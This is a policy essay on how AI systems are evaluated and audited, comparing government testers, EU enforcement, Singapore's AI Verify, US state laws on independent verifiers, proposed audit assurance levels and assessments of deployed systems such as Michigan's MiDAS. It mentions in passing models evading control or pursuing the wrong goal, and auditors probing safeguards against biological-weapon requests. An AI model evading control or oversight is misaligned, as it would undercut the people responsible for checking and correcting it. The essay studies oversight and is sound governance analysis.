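The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It and its British counterpart jointly tested models, including OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The Trump administration renamed the American centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security risks and the assessment of foreign models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

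The centre has done useful technical work. Its testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker impersonate a user, and Burges Salmon reported that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In July 2026, the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model trailed the leading American closed models in cybersecurity.

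The US government is disclosing less and less about how it tests models. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it had still not released the text. Companies and officials who have a copy can use the framework, but if a company announces that its model has passed the government's tests, nobody else can tell which risks those tests covered or what would have counted as failing. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why it no longer released its reports on the safety of particular systems.

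Its leadership has been unstable too. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the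 centre.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. Both could happen, since a tester with direct access to the president can quickly get a dangerous model delayed but can also easily be asked to keep quiet. Outsiders would have some chance of noticing such requests if the centre published its results regularly, but they have very little chance when it publishes nothing and its reporting lines are informal.

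This shows how easily a public tester can lose its independence when its position rests on administrative decisions, though it doesn't prove that anyone has altered a finding. A fixed term for the director, a separate budget and a legal duty to publish would each make political pressure harder to apply. Some bills in Congress would instead enlarge the centre's role and have it license private verifiers, which would make its independence even more important.

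### The European Union

The EU has the legal powers that the British and American testers lack. The AI Act divides the work among several kinds of institution:

- The **AI Office**, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.
- The **scientific panel** advises it. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.
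- **Market surveillance authorities** in each member state check AI systems that are on sale or in use. They can demand documentation and make companies fix a system or withdraw it.
- **Notified bodies**, which are mostly private, certify some high-risk products before sale. Member states designate them and supervise their work.

Notified bodies assess only some high-risk AI systems. Providers of most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring tools, carry out their own conformity assessments. The main exception on the list is biometric systems, which need a notified body if the provider has not fully applied the relevant official standards. AI in products such as lifts goes through whatever outside checks the law already requires for the product.

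For a general-purpose model, the Act sets out how the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can move from a question to a fine:

1. It can start a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards.
2. It can formally request documents and information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and must mention the fines for misleading answers.
3. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. It can appoint outside experts to help. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
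4. It can ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. The Commission can fine a company that breaks its duties, withholds information or access, or ignores a request for measures. It must first give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

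These powers are recent. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act came into force in August 2024, that its duties apply in phases, and that Regulation 2026/1744 later revised the schedule for several high-risk duties. The last two rows show the dates that the European Parliament and the member states had backed for the postponement.

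| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts |

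For a year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce with fines, and the rules for high-risk hiring tools will not apply for some time. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared written policies and did not try to measure enforcement, note that the European model depends on adequate institutional capacity and on technical standards that are not yet complete. An office can make little use of a right to inspect source code if it lacks people who can interpret what they find.

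The EU is also less well placed than Britain to draw on classified knowledge. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the member states, not the Commission, run the intelligence agencies. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency. The ideal public tester would combine British expertise and connections with European legal powers, but no government has yet built one.

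### Singapore

Singapore's government supplies tests for companies to run on their own systems. In 2022, its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. In 2023, it made the software free for anyone to use and modify, and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it with industry.

A company installs the toolkit on its own computers, so its model and data can stay there. The software runs technical tests of the system's fairness, its robustness (whether small changes to the input upset the results) and how far users can explain its outputs. Staff then complete a checklist on the company's processes, with documents as evidence, and the toolkit produces a report. The framework covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety and human oversight. The original software suited systems that sort or score things, such as loan applications.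 In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a separate tool for testing large language models.

This approach avoids several of the problems that AISI and CAISI face. The state doesn't need access to secret models or a large team of evaluators, and companies have little reason to resist a free tool. The approach can also reach thousands of ordinary systems that no government laboratory would have time to test. Singapore has few frontier developers to supervise, so broad coverage is arguably worth more to it than a deep examination of one new model.

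But AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is free of bias or risk. The toolkit can calculate a fairness ratio, but the company has to decide which groups to compare and what ratio is good enough. Companies also choose whether to run the tests, and they supply the data. The vendor in the earlier hiring example could put its incomplete records into the toolkit and get the same reassuring ratio, so someone outside the company would still have to check the records.

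## The view that licensed private auditors should do the checking

AI companies have the skill to check frontier models, but they have a reason to pass them. A government tester has less reason to be lenient, but it may lack staff, money or legal powers. Some people therefore want the government to decide what companies must achieve and license private bodies to check whether they do. Those bodies would compete to build the expertise that government lacks. American legislators call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO).

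### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In outline, such a market works like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve it.
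3. Every company the policy covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.
4. The government watches the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

Hadfield and Clark argued that legislators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. In the market they proposed, a private regulator that invented a cheaper, equally effective test would win clients, so regulators would have a reason to invest in better methods. They could also change those methods without waiting for a new law.

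Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to stop a regulator from competing on leniency, but this only works if the government can measure results. It could do so for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to compare, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the risk of a catastrophe among its clients at 0.1% a year, while a lax one lets it reach 1%. The chance that the lax regulator still has a clean record after five years is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%, compared with 99.5% for the strict one. The government would probably see two identical records, and companies would prefer whichever regulator was cheaper. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires some of the expertise the market was meant to supply.

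### The state laws

No state has adopted the whole scheme. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. California will designate IVOs but does not require anyone to use them. Connecticut will approve a few IVOs and offer companies a modest legal advantage for using one.

| Law | Who must undergo a check | Who does the checking | Which risks | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
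| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the company; no licence needed | Catastrophic risks | The company publishes a redacted report; it faces a fine if it broke its own safety framework |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs that the state designates, under criteria due by 2028 | Risks of an AI system or model, with no fixed list | Nothing automatic; an audit can count as evidence if someone sues over harm |
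| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but it governs any audit of controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | Whatever the relevant state law covers | The auditor tells the company how it could fix the problem |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody; companies can volunteer from October 2027 | Up to five IVOs that the state approves | Risks that each IVO proposes to cover | The IVO can require corrections and suspend its verification |

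### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack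 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing such risks and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using models internally. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether the company has met these duties. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can, however, insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

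The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including how much power it gives the senior staff responsible for them. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act entitles these officials only to a redacted version, even if they ask to see the report, so the auditor may know more about the company than the state that has to enforce the law.

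The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company violates the act if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. A critical report is not itself a violation, though it could help prove one, and it does not oblige the company to withdraw the model. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers and a negligible share for the largest.

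A more serious weakness is that companies write the frameworks. The act lists the topics they must address but does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a company that promises little will find it easier to pass. The act also does not require the auditor to test a model, so an auditor could confirm that the company ran the tests it promised without learning whether those tests were any good.

Legislators changed the bill after hearing from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the emergency management agency, among others. They clarified the auditors' qualifications and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Didech, a legislator, defended keeping the audits, saying that boutique firms and large accounting firms could already do them, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. People disagree about whether there are enough qualified auditors.

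### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can become IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from its clients' control. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for instance over a misleading audit report or poor cybersecurity. IVOs will report on their methods every year. Hiring one is explicitly voluntary under the law.

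As it stood in June 2026, SB 813 would have created a commission to publish two kinds of standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and "advanced safety standards" would have described systems that went well beyond it. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The final version has no commission, so California will set criteria for IVOs without deciding how safe an AI system should be. To write those criteria, the agency will consult working groups, whose members must include engineers from competing AI companies, and consider existing standards.

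The other law regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must join a public registry before selling or conducting audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI rules. They join by filing information about their methods and standards, without having their competence examined. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules.

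Several of those rules protect independence. Auditors cannot assess their own work. They cannot assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client with material responsibility for the audit's subject in the previous 12 months. The people doing the audit cannot negotiate for a job with the client while it is under way. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking such a job, but the enacted version lets them take one as soon as they finish. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

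Supervising auditors costs money. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the federal testing centre's entire annual budget.

### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut's pilot is closest in spirit to a regulatory market. In a statement that Fathom published, Hadfield welcomed it as turning the concept of independent verification into "a working framework". She said that government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies opt in for the benefits. Making participation voluntary is a large departure from the original proposal, which required companies to buy regulation from one provider or another.

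The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) also leaves more of the goal-setting to the experts than Hadfield's description suggests. An organisation applying to become an IVO proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable, how to measure that risk and what the targets should be. The Department of Consumer Protection then approves or rejects the application, and it can approve no more than five IVOs. This could produce useful experiments, since each IVO might try a different method. It also lets a private body draft the definition of acceptable risk that its customers will have to meet.

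An IVO must reassess a model after any material change, such as new training data or a new intended use. The state can revoke an IVO's approval if a material deficiency in its methods results in a verified model causing the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. The threat of revocation is real for common harms but weak for catastrophes, because the pilot lasts only three and a half years, until March 2031, and a lax IVO would probably get through it without a disaster. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts.

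Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have. The General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, provides $25,000 for the study. The report was due on 1 November 2026.

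### The federal proposals

Two federal proposals would combine a licence with a duty to undergo checks, as Hadfield and Clark intended. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the state measures.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, sets out twice-yearly audits of frontier models for catastrophic risk by IVOs that the federal testing centre would license. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department to assess very large developers every six months.

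Neither was law by October. In September, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled and expected other states to follow California in 2027. If Congress passes an audit requirement, companies may not need separate audits for Illinois, because the state lets them comply by following a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements.

Some of the companies that would be audited support the idea. In 2024, Anthropic said third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but it was not yet obvious what to test for. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also called for a power to block or reverse releases, similar to aviation regulators' power to ground aircraft. Anthropic's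 accompanying framework would let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report, subject to confidentiality.

Kalkar and colleagues are wary of this support. They report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They think making catastrophe the default concern lets developers set the agenda and causes audits to miss more common harms. The criticism applies to the Illinois act and both federal proposals, but less to Connecticut's pilot, which also covers personal injury, property damage and harm to privacy.

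The first audits of this kind will probably happen before any of these licensing schemes is in operation. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to engage auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California's criteria for IVOs are due.

### What an audit of a frontier developer could examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such audits. Under its definition, independent outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and assess whether its systems and conduct meet the applicable standards.

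Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal or making harmful errors;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data;
- harms that emerge from how people use AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm.

This is much broader than the Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk. A chatbot that encouraged several users to harm themselves would fall under the last category but not under the Illinois definition.

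Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor to examine the whole company. A test of a released model does not cover a stronger model that staff already use internally, or a manager who can overrule the safety team. They call judging a company's overall risk from one component alone an "abstraction error". Their auditor would examine digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and might need access to a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. The company could protect its most sensitive material by showing it to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

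Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4.

| Level | Access and methods | Remaining doubt | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | The information may be wrong or incomplete, and there may be risks elsewhere in the company | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
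| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The auditor still has to take some of the company's evidence on trust | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | A company determined to deceive the auditor might succeed | Not yet feasible |
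| AAL-4 | The auditor verifies continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | The auditor can rule out major deception, but could still misjudge a risk | Not yet feasible |

An invented example shows how the levels might differ. A developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditor tries to get past the safeguards on the public version of the model and reads the company's description of them, but has to trust that every customer gets the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor also reads internal records and interviews engineers, and discovers that the company switched the safeguards off for one large customer. At AAL-3, the auditor looks for independent evidence to check whether the internal records are genuine. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out an unprotected copy running on chips the company never declared. Governments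 checking one another's compliance with a treaty would face a similar problem.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so making it the baseline would extend the best existing assessments to companies that now have weaker ones. AAL-2 is more demanding, and it is the more important of the two recommendations because it is the first level at which an auditor could be expected to find most of the internal governance failures that have troubled AI companies, such as managers dismissing safety warnings.

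Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or might sell services to companies seeking audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The levels are still useful to a sceptic, because a company that advertises an AAL-1 audit would be admitting that its auditor took a good deal on trust, whereas an "independent audit" could mean almost anything.

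### How far the comparison with financial audit holds

Supporters of private auditing often point to accountancy, where auditors read contracts and bank records that the public never sees and publish conclusions that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues note that companies also show sensitive information to potential buyers and to security testers they hire to break into their systems. These practices weaken the argument that AI companies' secrets are too valuable to show any outsider.

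The new laws borrow much from accounting. Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature and an assessment of internal controls. California's power to suspend IVOs resembles the powers of the oversight board for auditors that Congress created in 2002, after the auditor of the energy company Enron approved misleading accounts. Illinois has no such body to check its AI auditors.

The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on standards. Auditing standards cover how an auditor should gather and weigh evidence, while accounting standards cover what a company's accounts should show. The Illinois act requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI has no equivalent of accounting standards. Accountants working from the same ledger should arrive at nearly the same profit, but two AI auditors might both find that a safeguard fails once in every thousand attacks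 and still disagree about whether it passes.

Accountants also have conventions about which errors matter. They commonly treat an error as material if it exceeds about 5% of a company's profit. The Illinois act requires auditors to report "material" deviations from a company's duties but sets no such threshold. California's registry law requires auditors to use widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for cases where there are none.

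The evidence also differs from that in financial auditing. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds, but an AI auditor often has no outside source to check a developer's records against. Financial audits mostly concern the past year, whereas an AI auditor has to judge how a model might behave in situations that nobody has tried. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise without meaningful standards.

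One reply is that standards do not have to come before audits. American law began to require audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, when the profession's rules were still thin. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of assets, including inventory. Its auditors had not inspected the warehouses, because normal practice did not require it. Afterwards, the profession made it standard to observe a company's inventory and to confirm with its customers what they owed.

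AI auditing could mature in the same way, and early audits would at least show where standards are missing. But failures in financial auditing cost investors money, whereas a failed audit of a safeguard against biological weapons could lead to many deaths, and there might be no second chance to improve the method. It makes sense to agree on minimum standards for the worst risks before anyone relies on a clean audit, while auditors can learn from their mistakes on less severe risks.

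### Whether verified companies should get legal protection

A voluntary scheme has to offer companies something in return for joining, and the 2025 version of SB 813 offered protection in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) even described the effect as "civil immunity".

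That description was too strong, because a court could have overturned the presumption, but the protection could still have mattered. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness. A certificate would have made this harder, and the company would have held much of the evidence they needed.

Such protection can also make a company less careful. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. It prevents $3 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. If victims would win compensation half the time, the measure saves the company $1.5 million in expected damages, and the company will pay for it. If a certificate reduces the victims' chance of winning to one in five, the measure saves the company only $600,000, and a company that looks only at its own costs will not adopt it.

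Supporters can answer that a good verifier would insist on the measure before issuing the certificate and so, unlike a court, would act before anyone was hurt. This is a fair reply if the verifier knows about the measure, keeps up with changes to the model and is willing to lose a client. If it fails any of these conditions, the victims bear the consequences. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect the verifier as well, which would remove another reason for it to be careful. A law that shielded both might leave an injured person with nobody they could successfully sue.

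The enacted laws offer much less. In California, an audit under the standards the agency identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. American courts already treat evidence that a company followed industry custom in much the same way. Connecticut allows verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for risks within the approved scope. A company cannot use it against the state, and loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make the corrections the IVO required.

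These limits protect victims, but they may give companies little reason to volunteer. Connecticut's evaluators will look at how many companies took part, which should give some evidence of whether the incentive was large enough. Illinois avoided the trade-off by requiring audits, and its act does not change companies' liability under other laws. Requiring audits is probably justified if they are valuable enough for a state to offer legal immunity in exchange for them.

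## The view that AI should be assessed where it is used

The Illinois act and both federal proposals send auditors to the companies that build the largest models. But some researchers think much of the checking should happen in the hospitals, councils, schools and firms that use AI. They argue that harm usually arises when a system interacts with particular people, staff and procedures, so testing the model alone misses much of it.

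*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost in future. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers who examined the algorithm in 2019 found that a measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A tester who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs well could have passed it, because the mistake was in using predicted costs to decide who needed extra care.

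Kalkar and colleagues think the emerging American schemes confuse whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should support. A developer wants to know whether it can release a model, while a school wants to know whether a tutoring program will help its own pupils. The school can't learn that from a list of the model's dangerous capabilities. Many organisations are in the school's position. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

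Assessing AI where it is used does not guarantee a good assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main ways a system causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which covers a specific use but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

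### The evaluation boundary

Kalkar and colleagues want every evaluation to come with an evaluation boundary, a written record of what the evaluator examined and the conditions under which the finding holds. For an invented tool that screens applicants for warehouse jobs, it might look like this:

| What the boundary records | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2, including the language model it runs on and its link to the employer's personnel software |
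| Purpose and setting | Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs at one firm; not for promotions or dismissals |
| People and decisions | Two recruiters use the tool, and a recruiter makes every decision to reject an applicant |
| Data and connected tools | Application forms go in, and a score from 1 to 100 comes out |
| Controls | A manager reviews a sample of rejections each week |
| Exclusions | The evaluator did not test the video interview feature, so the finding does not cover it |

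The finding applies to that service, not to the vendor, the brand or the underlying model. If the vendor switches to a new model, someone has to review the finding. If a hospital buys the same tool to screen nurses, the warehouse result does not automatically carry over, because the applicants, the data and the recruiters' habits are different. The habits can matter as much as the software. If recruiters at one firm read every low-scoring application while those at another simply accepted the scores, the two firms would treat applicants very differently with the same software.

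The setting also determines whether a system needs an independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may warrant one. An employee can correct a clumsy email before sending it, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for requiring an evaluation, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether they can contest the decision. For other uses, the developer's own tests or the sector's existing rules may be enough.

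Even with that filter, a strict reading of the boundary would be very expensive. Leading labs release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If 100 employers used a tool that changed models that often, and every change invalidated every finding, that tool alone would need 600 evaluations a year. Kalkar and colleagues say only that findings should not transfer "automatically", so an evaluator could presumably reuse most of an earlier finding after checking what had changed. But they give no rule for how different two workplaces must be before a finding stops holding. Until there is one, vendors will have a strong incentive to argue that their customers are similar enough for findings to transfer between them.

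### Unemployment benefits in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. The agency had spent over $44 million and 26 months on it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency hoped the system would let it cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how MiDAS worked. The system compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or picked an answer that the system treated as a sign of fraud, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud. It then imposed a penalty of up to four times the benefits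 received and began taking the money from wages and tax refunds without a prior hearing. Until August 2015, no human took part in these decisions.

A later state review of more than 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93% involved no fraud. Carr (2024) reported in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

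A test of the software alone could have missed most of this. The matching might have worked exactly as its designers intended, since two records can disagree because an employer made a typing error. Much of the damage came from treating people who didn't respond as guilty and from leaving out the staff who might have asked what had happened. MiDAS was far simpler than a modern language model, but a better model would have helped little while a failure to respond counted as an admission of fraud. Checking the results could have been easy. At the error rate the review found, anyone who read the files for 50 randomly chosen fraud findings would have expected to find 46 or 47 mistakes.

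The agency also depended on a contractor, FAST Enterprises, to get data out of the system. According to a 2026 study by Escher, Banovic and Green, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, the agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits.

The agency has defended its cooperation with the auditors, though it is unclear whether the dispute concerned the same episode. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), a response to a critical audit in January 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency described 19 months of work to provide the information the auditors needed. WKAR (2023) reported that the agency's director accused the auditors of penalising it for not supplying data it was still working through. But in *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a reply to another audit, the agency also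 blamed an ageing system and "vendor dependence" for its slowness to make changes. It has hired a different contractor, Deloitte, to build a $78 million replacement that should give it easier access to its own data.

A public body can therefore be responsible for a system it cannot fully inspect. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish upstream information, which the developer holds about how it built the system, from downstream information about what happens in use. Deployers hold much of the downstream information, but often nobody collects it. An evaluator of a deployed system needs both kinds, so Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers share what they hold with that evaluator as well.

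### Special-needs education in Britain

In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) studied how UK local authorities apply national principles for responsible AI. They focused on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where councils have strict legal duties and handle very sensitive records. Between June and August 2025, they interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from the voluntary sector for 30 to 45 minutes each. They sorted the answers into themes and compared them with policy documents and audit reports.

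Interviewees described five problems: staff using AI tools without approval, dependence on large suppliers, an unprepared workforce, a lack of standard definitions and measurements, and gaps in human accountability. They said council staff were secretly pasting sensitive case notes into public tools such as ChatGPT, although national guidance told civil servants never to do this with personal data. One said council traffic to ChatGPT had grown by more than a thousand users a month.

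To discover this, an assessor would have had to look at network records or talk to caseworkers in a way that made it safe for them to answer honestly. Testing ChatGPT or auditing the systems a council had officially bought would not have revealed it.

The study also shows that councils would find it hard to do such work themselves. They often lack the money or technical staff to carry out national AI policies, and they would have no standard measurements for testing a tool. A council that found a fault might struggle to get it repaired. Interviewees described a market with very few specialist suppliers, and one said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they asked for changes.

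The researchers interviewed only seventeen people, whom they found through professional networks and recommendations, so the findings don't establish how common any of these problems is. They interviewed professionals but not the families who depend on the services. The findings are still useful as a list of things that a test of the model would leave out.

Assessing AI where it is used requires more checking in places that have few people to do it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects that audits put the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. Even much larger public bodies struggle. According to PA Times, a Brookings analysis found that more than 85% of the US government's high-impact AI systems lacked key safeguards in 2025.

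### Outsider audits and the people affected

In an outsider audit, journalists, academics or campaigners who have no contract with the developer or deployer gather their own evidence about an AI system. They can feed it many real or invented cases and compare the results, ask its users to donate their data, or request public records.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found that large, targeted audits contributed to decisions to abandon algorithms, although public records requests sometimes gave critics only part of what they wanted. Research on abandoned algorithms tends to overlook audits that changed nothing, so this is better evidence that outsiders can succeed than that they usually do.

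The people an AI system affects often know where to look for problems. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) reports a two-year audit of Uber's pay and pricing algorithms in which workers and organisers supplied the concerns, the hypotheses and much of the strategy. The auditors obtained data through subject access requests, which let people exercise their legal right to see the data a company holds about them. They found evidence of several harmful trends, and a workers' organisation used the results in its campaigns. An auditor hired by Uber might never have started from the drivers' suspicions. But drivers have a stake in the results, and those who share their data may not be typical, so audits like this need the same scrutiny as a company's own tests.

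Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, proposed that affected people and other interested groups help choose what to measure before a system goes into use, and revisit those measures regularly. In their invented example, a company building an AI assistant for parents works with parents, nurseries and local government. One risk they would monitor is that parents spend less time with their children, which ordinary tests of a model would not detect.

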